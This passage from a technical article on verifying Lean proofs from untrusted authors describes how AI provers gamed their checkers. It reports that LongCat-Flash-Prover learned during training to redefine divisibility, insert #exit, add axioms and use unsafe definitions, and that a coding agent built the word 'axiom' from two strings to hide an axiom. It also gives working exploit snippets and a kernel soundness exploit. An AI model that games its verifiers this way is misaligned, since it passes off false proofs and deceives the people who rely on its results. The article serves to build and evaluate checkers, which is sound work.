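  add _ _ := 5

-- in the file that the reader opens
theorem surprise : 2 + 2 = 5 := rfl
```

Lean's standard addition on the natural numbers has the same priority but is older, so Lean chooses `alwaysFive`. Leaving the numerals in their short form, the elaborated left-hand side changes by one name:

```
usual meaning: @HAdd.hAdd Nat Nat Nat (@instHAdd Nat instAddNat) 2 2
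stored term:   @HAdd.hAdd Nat Nat Nat (@instHAdd Nat alwaysFive) 2 2
```

The instance can be hundreds of files away from the theorem, as long as a chain of imports connects them. Someone who read all of the theorem's file would find nothing wrong with it.

Lean accepts `alwaysFive` because the class `Add` requires only a function that takes two values and returns a third, and the function doesn't have to obey any laws. Mathlib's class of commutative rings does include laws, so a fake instance of it would need proofs that, for example, a + b = b + a and a + 0 = a. The classes behind the basic symbols are therefore the easiest targets.

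### A Putnam problem without the number theory

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LongCat-Flash-Prover*, describe a prover model from the Chinese company Meituan that learned to cheat during training. To illustrate the methods they found in its proofs, they use Problem B3 of the 2025 Putnam, the competition behind PutnamBench. The problem concerns a non-empty set S of positive integers. Whenever n is in S, every positive divisor of 2025ⁿ − 15ⁿ is in S too. Must S contain every positive integer? The answer is yes, and the Lean statement includes it as `True`:

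```lean
theorem putnam_2025_b3 :
  ((True) : Prop) ↔
    ∀ S : Set ℕ, S.Nonempty →
      (∀ n ∈ S, 0 < n) →
      (∀ n ∈ S, ∀ d : ℕ, 0 < d →
        d ∣ (2025 ^ n - 15 ^ n) → d ∈ S) →
      S = {n : ℕ | 0 < n}
```

A genuine proof has to show why each positive integer is in S. The number 1 is in S because it divides every integer. Taking n = 1 gives 2025 − 15 = 2010 = 2 × 3 × 5 × 67, so 3 is in S, but 7 does not divide 2010. We can use n = 3 to show that 7 is in S. Dividing 2025 by 7 leaves remainder 2, and dividing 15 by 7 leaves remainder 1, so 2025³ − 15³ leaves the same remainder as 2³ − 1³ = 7 and is therefore divisible by 7. A full proof needs a similar argument that works for every positive integer.

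The cheating version adds one line above the theorem, shown here with a name for the instance:

```lean
local instance allDivide : Dvd ℕ := ⟨fun _ _ => True⟩
```

`Dvd` is the class behind the symbol `∣`. Under the new instance, "d divides m" is true for all natural numbers d and m. The theorem's text stays the same, but its elaborated form does not:

| | Benchmark file | Cheating file |
|---|---|---|
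| Visible text | `d ∣ (2025 ^ n - 15 ^ n)` | `d ∣ (2025 ^ n - 15 ^ n)` |
| Elaborated condition | `@Dvd.dvd ℕ Nat.instDvdNat d (2025 ^ n - 15 ^ n)` | `@Dvd.dvd ℕ allDivide d (2025 ^ n - 15 ^ n)` |
| Meaning | 2025ⁿ − 15ⁿ = d × c for some c | True |

The problem assumes that S contains every divisor of certain numbers. If everything counts as a divisor, the conclusion follows immediately. The printed proof takes any element n₀ of S and any positive d, uses the single word `trivial` to prove that d "divides" 2025^n₀ − 15^n₀, and concludes that d is in S. It never uses the numbers 2025 and 15, and would work as well with any other expression in their place.

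The word `local` limits the instance to the file or section in which it appears, so it doesn't change the meaning of `∣` in other files. The stored theorem still refers to `allDivide`, so anyone who imported the theorem and tried to apply it to ordinary divisibility would get a type error.

### Why replay and the axiom report pass these files

Replay only confirms the theorem that Lean stored, as with a redefined `+`. `allDivide` is a valid value of type `Dvd ℕ`, and the theorem about it has a valid proof, so neither replay with `--fresh` nor an independent kernel rejects the proof.

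The axiom report shows no unexpected axioms because the exploit adds a definition instead. Listing definitions too would make the report hard to use, since an ordinary Mathlib theorem depends on a great many of them.

According to the Lean manual, a pass from lean4checker is meaningful only if library authors do not use "Lean's extensibility to change the interpretation of the theorem statement".

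### The argument over reading the statement

In September 2023, after the participants in Limperg's thread agreed that Lean needed external checkers, Breitner pointed out that these would not solve the problem of misleading notation, because they check only elaborated terms while the user reads the source. He mentioned HOL Zero, a proof assistant whose design, as he understood it, focuses on preventing tricks with how it displays formulas.

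Buzzard had never worried much about notation. In his example, a million lines of code are presented as a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A reader can easily check the short statement for "notation nonsense" without reading the proof. An unchecked theorem like Limperg's seemed a bigger problem to him, because finding one means searching all the code, although a program can do that.

Wieser replied by pointing to the addition instance, which could be anywhere in the million lines. A reader can look up the instances behind a statement, but the trace of how Lean found them is "frequently" thousands of lines long.

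Instances are easier to check in a simple statement than in a complicated one. Fermat's Last Theorem needs only addition, powers and comparisons on the natural numbers, so a reader could check every instance by printing the statement with `pp.explicit`, an option that displays the arguments Lean usually hides. A theorem about more complicated objects may use instances that Lean assembled from many layers of Mathlib. In either case, the reader has to look up the definitions, because a cheat can give a fake instance a harmless name. If Lean prints the statement after loading the submission, the submission's printing rules may also affect what the reader sees.

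Geoffrey Irving proposed restating the theorem from scratch. For Fermat's Last Theorem, a short file could define the natural numbers, addition and powers without a library and state the theorem about them. The checker would then confirm that the long proof establishes the same statement. Wieser objected that the two statements would not be the same in Lean, where types with different names are different types even if their definitions are identical. Irving answered that proving the two versions of the natural numbers equivalent is not difficult, and that the long proof could include this step.

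Martin Dvořák sketched how this might look. He defined a type `MyNat` with a zero and a successor, then defined `MyAdd`, `MyMul` and `MyPow` on it by recursion. A function `toNat` converts each `MyNat` to an ordinary natural number. Three lemmas state that the new operations agree with the ordinary ones. The lemma for addition states that if `MyAdd a b = c`, then `a.toNat + b.toNat = c.toNat`. He used these lemmas to derive the theorem for `MyNat` from the suspicious one.

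Dvořák left the three lemmas unproved, but trying to prove them would expose a false addition. If the suspicious theorem used `alwaysFive`, the lemma would require 1 + 1 to equal both 2 and 5, so nobody could prove it. If it used the standard addition, the proof would be a routine induction.

The next day, Irving pointed out that the sketch starts by importing the untrusted file, and "all is lost if you do this". The supposedly trusted part comes after the import, so Lean reads it with whatever macros and notation the untrusted file has installed. Even Dvořák's final theorem uses the symbol `≠`, which an imported macro could redefine. The method also takes much more work for other theorems. Irving had called Fermat's Last Theorem a particularly easy case, whereas a similar file for the Riemann hypothesis would have to rebuild the complex numbers and the zeta function.

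De Moura's answer to Breitner was to print the statement with separate software. Gabriel Ebner's trepplein, an external checker for Lean 3, had its own pretty-printer, which turns terms back into readable text. De Moura said he had stressed the importance of such printers in several talks. The Lean manual still recommends investigating a doubtful statement and every definition it refers to, and notes that some external checkers can print terms in a raw form that the source file's notation doesn't affect. Raw output reveals that the macro turned sums into products. It reveals Wieser's instance only if the printer shows instances, and the reader must then read the long output that Wieser described.

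### Comparing elaborated statements

A program can compare two terms of any length. The verifier writes the theorem in a separate file that imports only trusted libraries, and Lean elaborates it without loading anything from the submission. The checker then compares this trusted statement with the one stored under the same name in the submission. For the square root example, `verify_proof` reports a mismatch between the trusted `√4 = 4`, which is how Mathlib displays `Real.sqrt 4 = 4`, and the submission's `hack.sqrt 4 = 4`. For the Putnam problem, the same comparison would find `allDivide` in the submission where the trusted statement has `Nat.instDvdNat`.

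The version with `allDivide` keeps every character of the theorem, so comparing the theorem's source text would not catch it. Wang and colleagues' original checks confirmed that the target theorem's definition was unchanged, but let the model edit everything around it.

The checker must also compare the definitions that the statement uses. Wang and colleagues imagine that the benchmark file for B3 had defined `year` as 2025 and written the expression as `year ^ n - 15 ^ n`. A prover could cheat by defining `year` as 15 in its own file. The expression would then always equal 0, which every number divides, and the theorem would again be trivial. Both files would elaborate the statement to the same term, containing the name `year`, so a checker could detect the change only by comparing the definitions of `year`. It must also compare any definitions that `year` depends on, directly or indirectly.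 According to the Lean manual, comparator checks all of these definitions.

If the statements and all these definitions match, the submission's notation, names and instances do not affect the theorem's meaning. The proof may still use them. A lemma about `allDivide` is harmless because it cannot prove a statement about ordinary divisibility without a valid argument connecting the two. The proof still needs to be replayed and its axioms checked.

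In the discussion *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, 2025), Niels Voss attributed the problem to Lean files mixing trusted and untrusted code. Readers have to trust the definitions and theorem statements but not the proofs, yet code from the untrusted part can "bleed into" the trusted part, for instance by redefining addition. Metamath Zero, a proof assistant designed for adversarial use, keeps the two parts in separate files. SafeVerify and comparator bring the same separation to Lean.

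### What people still have to judge

The comparison shows that the submission proves the trusted statement, but someone must still judge whether that statement expresses the intended mathematics. The verifier must also trust everything the file imports, since a fake instance there would alter the trusted statement.

Honest mistakes in the trusted statement are probably a more common problem than fake instances. Boris Alexeev, who has posted his own Lean proofs, said that when nobody is trying to cheat, the biggest problem is misformalization, where the Lean statement fails to capture the intended theorem. Rute wants the community to publish standard statements of open problems so that people can examine them before anyone claims a proof. Timothy Chow thought this approach suited famous conjectures better than the many lemmas in ordinary papers. Even with a cooperative author, the average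 referee would struggle to confirm that a lemma in Lean matches the one in the paper.

Reading an unfamiliar definition may not be enough to confirm that it is correct. Joseph Myers noted that Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's collection of open problems in Lean, contained more than 4,000 lines of supporting material that might belong in Mathlib. Some of its definitions may need further lemmas to show that they mean what their authors intended. Commelin had made a similar point about `RiemannHypothesis` in 2023. Mathematicians prove many results that assume the hypothesis, and anyone who tried this in Lean would probably soon notice a faulty definition.

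Training a prover can require far more statements than people can examine this way. Wang and colleagues have their model translate problems into Lean, and use the combined votes of two other language models to decide whether each translation is faithful. They also judged some official benchmark statements to be wrong and replaced them with their own model's versions. Comparing terms cannot catch a mistake at this stage, because the checker then compares every proof against the mistaken statement.

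## Cheating found in the output of AI provers

While training LongCat-Flash-Prover, Wang and colleagues identified nine methods of cheating in its output, including changing the meaning of "divides", as in Problem B3. The model has 560 billion parameters, about 27 billion of which are active at a time. During training, it could send a draft to Lean, read the response and revise the draft before submitting an answer, so it could test a trick in the same way as a proof.

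Around the 80th step of reinforcement learning, the share of attempts that passed rose sharply. Wang and colleagues traced the rise to weaknesses in their checking program. The program required the file to compile without errors or `sorry`, and the target theorem to match the original, but the model could change everything else in the file. A prover needs some of this freedom because many proofs depend on helper lemmas, but the model could also add axioms, instances and new syntax. According to the paper, the weaknesses came from existing open-source evaluation software, so other developers' scores from the same software could also include false proofs.

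### The nine patterns

To classify the tricks, Wang and colleagues compared the syntax of the benchmark problems with that of the cheating model's proofs:

| Pattern | What the submission does |
|---|---|
| Changed theorem | Keeps the theorem's name but states something trivial, such as `True ↔ True` |
| Early exit | Puts the command `#exit` above the theorem, so Lean never reads it |
| Unproven assumptions | Declares an axiom, such as one asserting `False`, and derives the theorem from it |
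| Custom syntax | Adds macros, notation or elaborators that bypass normal elaboration or suppress kernel errors |
| Skipped safety checks | Marks definitions `unsafe` or `partial` to get around Lean's termination and type checks |
| Global variables | Uses `variable` to give the theorem an extra premise, which may be contradictory |
| Redefined concepts | Gives a new meaning to a name in the statement, such as `Set` or `Nonempty` |
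| Local instances | Changes what a symbol such as `∣` means on a type |
| Altered prerequisites | Changes a definition supplied with the problem, such as `year` from 2025 to 15 |

The patterns come from the model's output, but the paper calls its code samples "demonstrations", and some of them are clearly not copied from that output. The sample for redefined concepts uses a hypothetical version of Problem B3 that contains a function called `pow`, and it names the theorem `putnam_2025_b3_hijacked`. The sample for unsafe definitions would not compile as printed, because its first definition uses the theorem before it is declared. Lean allows that only inside a `mutual` block, which is for definitions that refer to each other. The samples explain the methods, but they aren't evidence of how the model used them. The paper also doesn't report how often each pattern occurred.

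The early exit takes advantage of a checker that looks at the source text and Lean's messages separately:

```lean
import Mathlib

#exit

theorem two_eq_three : 2 = 3 := by
  anything at all
```

Lean stops processing the file at `#exit`, so it reports no error in the theorem below. A program that reads the source text still finds the theorem with its statement intact. If the checker only combines these two results, it accepts a theorem that Lean never processed. As with DeepSeek's `apply?` proofs, the theorem is missing from the environment, so looking it up by name in Lean fails.

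An unsafe definition does enter the environment. The shortest version of the trick is a statement whose proof is its own name:

```lean
unsafe def two_eq_three : 2 = 3 := two_eq_three
```

Lean would reject this circular proof in an ordinary theorem. It accepts the unsafe version because a program, unlike a proof, may call itself forever. The definition contains no axioms, so the axiom report is clean. Replay skips the definition.

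Ordinary theorems cannot use the false result, but a checker that looks only for a declaration with the right name and type would still accept it. The paper's demonstration changes the target from `theorem` to `unsafe def`. The checker therefore has to reject unsafe declarations explicitly, as AXLE's `verify_proof` does. The label `partial` is less useful for cheating because Lean accepts a partial definition only if it can show that the type has at least one element, which for a theorem would require already having a proof.

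### Hidden axioms

Custom syntax gives a cheat the most freedom, because the text of the file no longer shows what Lean will elaborate. Xin and colleagues constructed an example to test AXLE. The file defines a new command, `totally_safe_decl`, which has the same form as an axiom declaration. A macro replaces the command's keyword with `axiom` before Lean elaborates it, so the following line declares an axiom of `False`:

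```lean
totally_safe_decl hello_world : False
```

The file also defines a tactic called `fake_simp`, which closes a goal with `hello_world`. The last theorem states that 1 = 2. Its proof replaces the goal with `False`, from which anything follows, and then calls `fake_simp`. The file compiles, and someone who read only the last few lines might mistake the tactic for a variant of `simp`. `verify_proof` rejects the theorem because `hello_world` is not one of the three standard axioms.

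A search for the word "axiom" would also catch this file, since the word appears in the macro's definition. But coding agents have submitted at least one file that such a search would miss. Math Inc.'s *FormalQualBench* is a collection of theorems at the level of PhD qualifying exams, each presented as a small Lean file with the necessary definitions and one theorem whose proof is missing. According to Xin and colleagues, the coding agents Codex and OpenCode submitted solutions that passed an ordinary build but reached the goal through a workaround in the elaborator.

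One of these submissions was for the Banach–Stone theorem, which concerns how far the continuous functions on a compact space determine the space itself. The submission joined the strings "ax" and "iom" and had Lean elaborate the result as a command. It then used the new axiom to prove the theorem. The method works roughly like this:

```lean
import Lean
open Lean Elab Command

run_cmd
  let text := "ax" ++ "iom helper : False"
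  let cmd ← ofExcept
    (Parser.runParserCategory (← getEnv) `command text)
  elabCommand cmd

theorem two_eq_three : 2 = 3 := helper.elim
```

`run_cmd` runs the indented code while Lean processes the file. The code builds the text of an axiom declaration, passes it to Lean's parser and elaborates the command as if it had been written in the file, which adds `helper` to the environment in the usual way. This hides the axiom from someone searching the source, but it does not bypass the kernel, and the axiom report for `two_eq_three` still lists `helper`.

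Xin and colleagues do not say which agent wrote the Banach–Stone submission, what instructions it had, or how many submissions used a workaround. Splitting the keyword in two serves no purpose in an honest proof, so the agent is unlikely to have done it by accident. It may have been trying to satisfy a ban on the word, or to get past a filter it expected. Under the benchmark's instructions, users must check every proof with comparator and allow only the three standard axioms. This check is enough to reject the file.

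### What a list of banned words misses

A ban on words such as `axiom` has the same weakness as a search for `skipKernelTC`, because code can build the word while Lean is running. Adding `run_cmd` to the banned words would help only if they included every other command that runs code.

Many of the nine patterns need no suspicious keyword. The false divisibility instance uses `instance`, and the altered year uses `def`. Both keywords are common in legitimate Lean files, so banning them would reject many valid proofs.

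Even `axiom` can have a legitimate use in a prover's working files. LongCat-Flash-Prover can break a difficult theorem into a tree of smaller lemmas. After proving a lemma, the system gives it to the model as an axiom, without the proof, to save space. The prompt allows the model to use these axioms but not to add its own. A search for the word `axiom` cannot tell supplied axioms from added ones, but a program can do so by comparing the output with the original file.

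The axiom report in Hatfield's benchmark would have caught the Banach–Stone submission, but neither the report nor the list of banned words detects a redefined symbol. Hatfield acknowledged this after other Lean users raised it in February 2026, and planned to add comparator.

The benchmark's only verified solution had a different flaw. Gemini 3 Flash had apparently solved Green's Problem 24 in 178 seconds. Paul Lezeau pointed out that the formal statement, mislabelled as an open problem, was only a trivial upper bound already known in the literature. Hatfield said he would withdraw the claim. The proof may well have been valid, so stricter checking of it would not have revealed the mistake.

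### Comparing syntax trees

Wang and colleagues responded to the cheating by writing a small parser for Lean source. It turns a file into a syntax tree that records where each declaration begins and which part of it is the statement. Their checker then compares the submission's tree with that of the original problem.

Checking the syntax tree is more precise than searching for words, because it distinguishes an axiom declaration from the word "axiom" in a comment. A program can detect that a submission has changed the definition of `year` or added an instance for `∣`, even though the theorem itself looks the same. It can also allow new lemmas while rejecting new axioms.

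After adding this check to the reward, Wang and colleagues resumed training from the 80th step. They then gave 1,024 training problems to two versions of the model. One had continued to step 100 with the old reward, and the other had reached step 96 with the new one. The table shows how many proofs remained as they added each check:

| Checks applied | Old reward, step 100 | New reward, step 96 |
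|---|---|---|
| Lean accepts the file | 1,003 (97.9%) | 715 (69.8%) |
| Target theorem also matches | 999 (97.6%) | 702 (68.6%) |
| Syntax tree also passes | 286 (27.9%) | 499 (48.7%) |

The first model seemed to solve almost everything under the old checks, but the syntax-tree check rejected 713 of its 999 apparent successes (71%). The model trained with the new reward scored lower on the old checks but produced many more proofs that passed all three checks.

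The theorem comparison removed only four of the first model's proofs. The old reward already included this comparison, so changing the theorem received no reward, and nearly all the cheating took place in the part of the file that the reward did not cover. Some cheating continued under the new reward. The second model produced 203 proofs, 29% of its apparent successes, that passed the old checks but failed the new one.

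A pass rate this high also leaves little for training to improve. Suppose 31 of 32 attempts at a theorem pass by cheating, and the other is an honest attempt that fails. Under Kim and Yun's formula, each cheating attempt scores about 0.18 and the honest one about −5.6. Training would then push the model hardest away from the honest attempt. If all 32 attempts cheat successfully, they score the same and the model learns nothing from that theorem.

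The comparison covers only one training run, and the last row of the table depends on the syntax-tree check being right. The table doesn't show how many cheats got past that check or how many valid proofs it rejected. The check might, for example, reject a valid proof that adds a local instance or a new notation for a good reason.

Any Lean file can also extend Lean's grammar, and a parser outside Lean may misread everything that follows the new syntax. The checker can reject all new syntax, but it will then reject some legitimate proofs too. Code that runs during elaboration causes a similar problem. In the Banach–Stone submission, the syntax tree would contain two strings and an operation that joins them, but no axiom declaration. To stop this method, the checker has to reject the command that runs the code, which again requires a complete list of such commands.

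A syntax tree also does not show how Lean elaborated the source. The expression `d ∣ m` has the same tree whichever instance Lean selects, so the checker has to detect the line that adds a new instance, which could be in an imported file. A proof that uses `apply?` can have an ordinary tree too, because `apply?` is a standard tactic.

Some developers add a language model as a reviewer. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (Requena, Letson and colleagues, 2026) describes AxProverBase, an agent that repeatedly writes a proof, compiles it and revises it. A program first rejects any attempt that contains `sorry`, `admit`, an additional axiom or a suggestion tactic such as `apply?`. A language model then checks that the theorem's statement is unchanged and looks for other tricks, including metaprograms.

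The agent's output format also gives it less room to cheat than LongCat-Flash-Prover had. The agent submits any extra imports, the namespaces to open and the updated theorem, rather than a whole file. A model could still put other commands in the space for the theorem, so the reviewer has to check for them. A reviewer may recognize a trick that nobody thought to list, but it reads the same source text as a person would and can make mistakes. Requena and colleagues suggest SafeVerify or leanchecker as stronger verification for future versions.

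### How often provers cheat

LongCat-Flash-Prover's 71% comes from a model that had spent some 20 training steps being rewarded for cheating, so it says little about how often other models cheat. Better evidence on ordinary use comes from Patel (2025), in *Tool to verify a solution solves the actual problem?*, who gave coding agents problems from several benchmarks, including miniF2F and PutnamBench. Patel ran SafeVerify on the solutions that compiled without `sorry`:

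| Agent and model | Compiled | Passed SafeVerify | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, Opus 4.5 | 234 | 203 | 13% |
| Codex, GPT-5.1-Codex | 92 | 90 | 2% |
| Claude, Sonnet 4.5 | 45 | 39 | 13% |

SafeVerify rejected 39 of the 371 solutions, or about 11%. Most of the rejected solutions used `native_decide`, which Patel had not heard of and so had not told the agents to avoid. Often the tactic only settled a minor calculation, such as the greatest common divisor of 90 and 92, but in one case it was the whole proof. A 1990 Putnam problem asks how many pairs of subsets of the numbers from 1 to 10 satisfy a certain condition. The agent had the computer check all of the roughly one million pairs and count those that qualify.

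Patel considers this unfair for a competition in which people cannot use brute force. But the agent explained the method in a comment in the file, and the answer is correct if Lean's compiler is correct, so the dispute is about which methods to allow. Sonnet 4.5 violated the rules more clearly by occasionally introducing axioms, which its instructions prohibited. Patel doesn't say how many times this happened.

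A rejection by SafeVerify can also be a false alarm. When Xin and colleagues ran it on their 1,000 production requests, it rejected seven submissions that both `verify_proof` and comparator accepted. It rejected all seven because Lean gives private helper declarations different internal names in different files. The true rate of the kinds of cheating SafeVerify detects is therefore probably well below 11% in Patel's sample.

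The AXLE sample addresses the narrower question of whether proofs that pass the axiom and statement checks have bypassed the kernel. Xin and colleagues found none that had, but the 58 accepted proofs are too few to rule out rare cases.

Vamshi and Yang's audit covers more proofs but only one kind of defect, dependence on `sorryAx`. They began by looking for the combination of `apply?` and cardinal lemmas that DeepSeek had described because, they explain, they are not Lean experts and could not derive new warning signs themselves. When a proof contained a suspicious construction, they removed it and confirmed that the proof no longer compiled. The audit found no dependence on `sorryAx` in the proofs from Goedel-Prover and Kimina-Prover, but those proofs could still contain redefined symbols or unchecked theorems.

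Much of what people know about editing the environment comes from examples they wrote to test checkers, including the one that `verify_proof` misses. Oliver Dressler, who joined the discussion that Patel had started, has collected further test cases and run several verifiers on them. These tests reveal weaknesses in the checkers but not whether any model has exploited them. A model wrote the hidden axiom in the Banach–Stone submission, but that axiom entered the environment through the kernel. The observed behaviour closest to bypassing the kernel is the custom syntax pattern in LongCat-Flash-Prover's output, which Wang and colleagues describe as including attempts to suppress kernel errors. Without the original proofs or a count, it is hard to tell how far those attempts went.

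In February 2026, Adomas Baliuka wrote in Hatfield's discussion that he knew of no language model that had used such tricks to cheat on a benchmark. He expected them to appear in time, especially when models train on direct feedback from Lean. The LongCat-Flash-Prover paper came out the following month. The model's developers discovered the cheating after a sharp rise in the pass rate made them suspicious. A trick that worked on only a few problems would have raised it too little for anyone to notice.

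## Checkers that compare the proof with a trusted statement

On 7 May 2025, days after Lean users had worked out how DeepSeek's unfinished proofs passed, Rute proposed an official checker for proofs from untrusted authors. Rute's first example was a file that redefines `+`, proves 1 + 0 = 0 and passes all of Lean's official checks.

The proposed checker would run exported proofs through a trusted kernel and list the axioms behind each declaration. It would also compare the submission with a reference file to confirm that both contain a theorem with the same name and elaborated statement. Rute accepted that a cautious checker might reject some valid proofs, but said that it should never accept an invalid one and that Lean's developers should treat any false acceptance as seriously as a kernel bug.

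Carneiro doubted that comparing two environments was the right design, because Lean doesn't handle unrelated environments well. He suggested that the submission should build on the trusted file instead:

```lean
-- trusted file
def Goal : Prop := ∀ a b : Nat, a + b = b + a

-- submission, which imports the trusted file
theorem proof_of_goal : Goal := Nat.add_comm
```

The checker then needs only one environment, where it uses the kernel to check whether `proof_of_goal` proves `Goal`. Carneiro also disliked reference files that state the theorem with `sorry`, because a submission might cite the unfinished theorem. Rute replied that benchmarks rarely package a theorem as a single named proposition, and that some require a definition as well as a proof about it. Carneiro thought an author could bundle the definition and the proof, but admitted that this works badly for definitions that apply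 at every universe level. SafeVerify and Comparator, now the two most widely used checkers, both compare two environments.

### SafeVerify

SafeVerify already did most of what Rute wanted, though it had no official support. The user first compiles a target file, which contains the trusted statements, and a submission:

```
lake env lean -o target.olean Target.lean
lake env lean -o submission.olean Submission.lean
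lake exe safe_verify target.olean submission.olean
```

SafeVerify replays the declarations of the target and submission files through the kernel, so no theorem gets through unchecked. It then looks for each of the target's declarations in the submission. The name must match, so a theorem that Lean never stored counts as missing. The kind must match, so an axiom cannot replace a theorem. The type must match, which catches an easier statement under the right name, including one altered by a macro or a new instance. For a definition, SafeVerify also compares the bodies, so a submission cannot change `year` from 2025 to 15. Finally, it collects the axioms from the replayed environment and allows only the three standard ones.

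Coding tasks often leave a function for the submission to write, so SafeVerify lets a submission replace any definition that depends on `sorry`. According to the documentation of *SafeVerify*, this can let the submission replace more definitions than the author intended. If the target leaves a function `f` unfinished and defines `g` using `f`, then `g` also depends on `sorry`, and the submission may rewrite it. The documentation suggests making `g` take a function as an input, so that its definition no longer depends on `sorry`.

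Rute asked Carneiro whether he could break SafeVerify. Carneiro thought it looked "pretty good" but noticed that it replays only the submitted file and trusts whatever that file imports. An attacker who controls an imported file could put a false theorem there. SafeVerify's developer had accepted this risk because submissions to the websites that used it were single files. For larger submissions, the developer suggested replaying every import except trusted libraries such as Mathlib.

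SafeVerify also starts from compiled files, which leaves the user to find a safe way of compiling the submission.

### Comparator

Comparator does the compilation itself. Henrik Böving developed it at the Lean FRO, the non-profit that maintains Lean, with feedback from the organisers of the AIMO competitions, in which AI systems solve olympiad-style mathematics problems. In reply to a question about the design from Rute (2025) in *FRO's new verifier*, Böving explained that the tool trusts the statement file completely and assumes the submission may be "arbitrarily evil".

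The verifier writes the trusted statement in a file called the challenge, and the submission goes in a file called the solution. A short configuration file names the theorems to check and the permitted axioms:

```json
{
  "challenge_module": "Challenge",
  "solution_module": "Solution",
  "theorem_names": ["sum_comm"],
  "permitted_axioms": ["propext", "Quot.sound", "Classical.choice"],
  "enable_nanoda": true
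}
```

The table lists what Comparator does with the solution, based on Böving's account and the documentation of *Comparator*:

| Step | Attack it answers |
|---|---|
| Build the solution in a sandbox | Code that runs during the build and tampers with the challenge or the checker |
| Export the compiled file to text, in a separate sandboxed process | A malformed .olean file that takes control of the program reading it |
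| Parse the text outside the sandbox | Terms that ordinary Lean code could not have built |
| Compare the statement, and every definition behind it, with the challenge | Altered notation, names, instances or definitions |
| Check the axioms against the permitted list | `sorry`, custom axioms and `native_decide` |
| Replay the solution's declarations through the kernel | Theorems added without a check |
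| Optionally check the same export with nanoda | A bug in the official kernel that nanoda does not share |

Exporting the proof in a separate process limits what a malicious .olean file can do. At worst, the attacker takes over the exporter and can send any text to Comparator. Comparator still accepts the text only if it describes a valid proof of the right theorem. If the exporter and the checker shared a process, the attacker might make the checker print an acceptance without a valid proof.

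The sandbox lets a build read the whole file system but write only to `/dev` and the project's `.lake` directory. The `.lake` directory contains Mathlib's compiled files, so a solution could alter them. But Comparator exports the challenge before the solution can alter these files, and it rechecks every declaration in the solution's export, including those from Mathlib. A false theorem inserted into Mathlib would fail the kernel's check, and an altered definition would fail the comparison if the statement used it.

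Comparator runs the official kernel inside Comparator's own process, without another sandbox. According to the documentation, this is safe because the worst remaining outcome is that the kernel accepts a bad proof, and a kernel in a separate process would accept the same proof.

Joseph Myers asked whether a solution could cheat by changing Lean's prelude, the basic definitions that every file normally imports. Böving conceded that the October 2025 version of Comparator would miss changes to parts of the prelude that the challenge did not use. The kernel treats some of these definitions specially. For example, it uses its own fast code to compare natural numbers, so a changed definition could give a different answer from the kernel's. By July 2026, Comparator always compared these specially treated definitions, whether or not the challenge mentioned them.

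Comparator also lets a challenge leave definitions for the solution to fill in, but it cannot judge whether the answer is acceptable. Suppose a challenge asks for a proposition equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, and the author expects either `True` or `False`. A solution can answer with `RiemannHypothesis` itself and prove the equivalence in one step. The documentation therefore requires an additional check of every such answer, possibly by a person.

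### The malformed-number exploit

*SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson, 2026), posted on 4 January 2026, gives a false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that lean4checker and SafeVerify both accepted but Comparator rejected. The proof's axiom report listed only `propext`.

The exploit used a metaprogram to create a value that Lean treated as a natural number, although its data in memory did not represent one. Ordinary Lean code cannot produce such a value. The metaprogram put the value in a definition and passed the definition to the kernel in the usual way, so the exploit did not need to skip the kernel's check.

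The kernel's fast code for comparing natural numbers assumes that its inputs are well formed. Given the malformed value and a certain large number N, it accepted proofs that the value was not at most N and that it was not greater than N. Every natural number is one or the other, so the two proofs give a contradiction, which implies any statement, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

The .olean file preserved the malformed value exactly. lean4checker and SafeVerify passed it to the same kernel, which made the same mistake. Comparator's exporter had to write the value as digits, and it wrote an ordinary number of about 4.3 billion. Comparator read those digits back as a normal natural number, which is smaller than N. The claim that the value was not at most N was now false, and the kernel rejected the proof.

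SafeVerify's developer released a fix five and a half hours after Hanson's post. The exploit depended on a definition marked `unsafe`, which SafeVerify was supposed to reject. But SafeVerify checked for unsafe definitions only after replay, which leaves them out, so it missed this one. The new version checks before replay. At first it also rejected every definition marked `partial`, but Rute pointed out that people use partial functions to write tactics, and later that morning the developer made that ban optional.

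The repair detects the unsafe definition but not the malformed number. Böving called the natural numbers "a red herring" because a crafted .olean file could contain other malformed data. For instance, each term carries a hash, a short number computed from its contents, which the kernel relies on when comparing terms. Böving was almost willing to bet that someone could exploit the kernel with a term carrying a false hash. On this view, the only consistent defence is not to load .olean files from an untrusted source.

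SafeVerify's developer agreed that Comparator's approach was safer but said the kernel's behaviour still felt like a bug, because any special code the kernel has for natural numbers should handle malformed ones. Hanson guessed that Lean's developers might not want to check every declaration for malformed data because it could slow the kernel down. Böving argued that everyday Lean is a fast path for well-intentioned users, so its kernel can assume that terms come from ordinary Lean code, and a separate checker should enforce that assumption when the author is not trusted. Comparator does this by rebuilding every term from text.

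Hanson noted that someone could in principle have used the exploit to claim bounties on TheoremMarketplace, a site that used SafeVerify to check proofs before paying for them. Vadim Fomin, who helped run the site, said that the site used play money, partly because he wasn't confident it was robust.

### AXLE's comparison of speed and verdicts

In June 2026, Xin and colleagues reported how fast `verify_proof`, SafeVerify and Comparator had handled their sample of 1,000 AXLE requests. They ran each tool on the same type of machine, with four requests at a time and a limit of 600 seconds per request:

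| Tool | Median time | Requests per second | Finished within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| `verify_proof` | 0.97 s | 0.43 | 100% |
| SafeVerify | 10.1 s | 0.107 | 99.9% |
| Comparator | 95.7 s | 0.026 | 93.8% |

Comparator's median time was 99 times that of `verify_proof`, but its throughput was only about 16 times lower. SafeVerify's throughput was about 4 times lower. Some submissions take a long time to elaborate whichever tool checks them, and these raise `verify_proof`'s average time far more than its median. With four requests running at once, the throughput figures imply average times of about 9 seconds for `verify_proof`, 37 for SafeVerify and 154 for Comparator, and someone deciding how many machines to buy needs these averages.

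Much of the difference comes from replay, which `verify_proof` skips. SafeVerify and Comparator also load the imported libraries again for each request.

Comparator and `verify_proof` agreed on all 938 requests that Comparator finished. The comparison with SafeVerify shows that at most one of the other 62 could have been a proof that `verify_proof` accepted, so almost none of the requests that timed out contained valid proofs.

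SafeVerify agreed with `verify_proof` on 992 of 999 requests. All seven disagreements were the false alarms over private helper declarations, whose internal names include the name of the file's module. If the target and the submission both contain a private lemma called `Paper.helper`, Lean stores two different names:

```
target:      _private.Target.0.Paper.helper
submission:  _private.Submission.0.Paper.helper
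```

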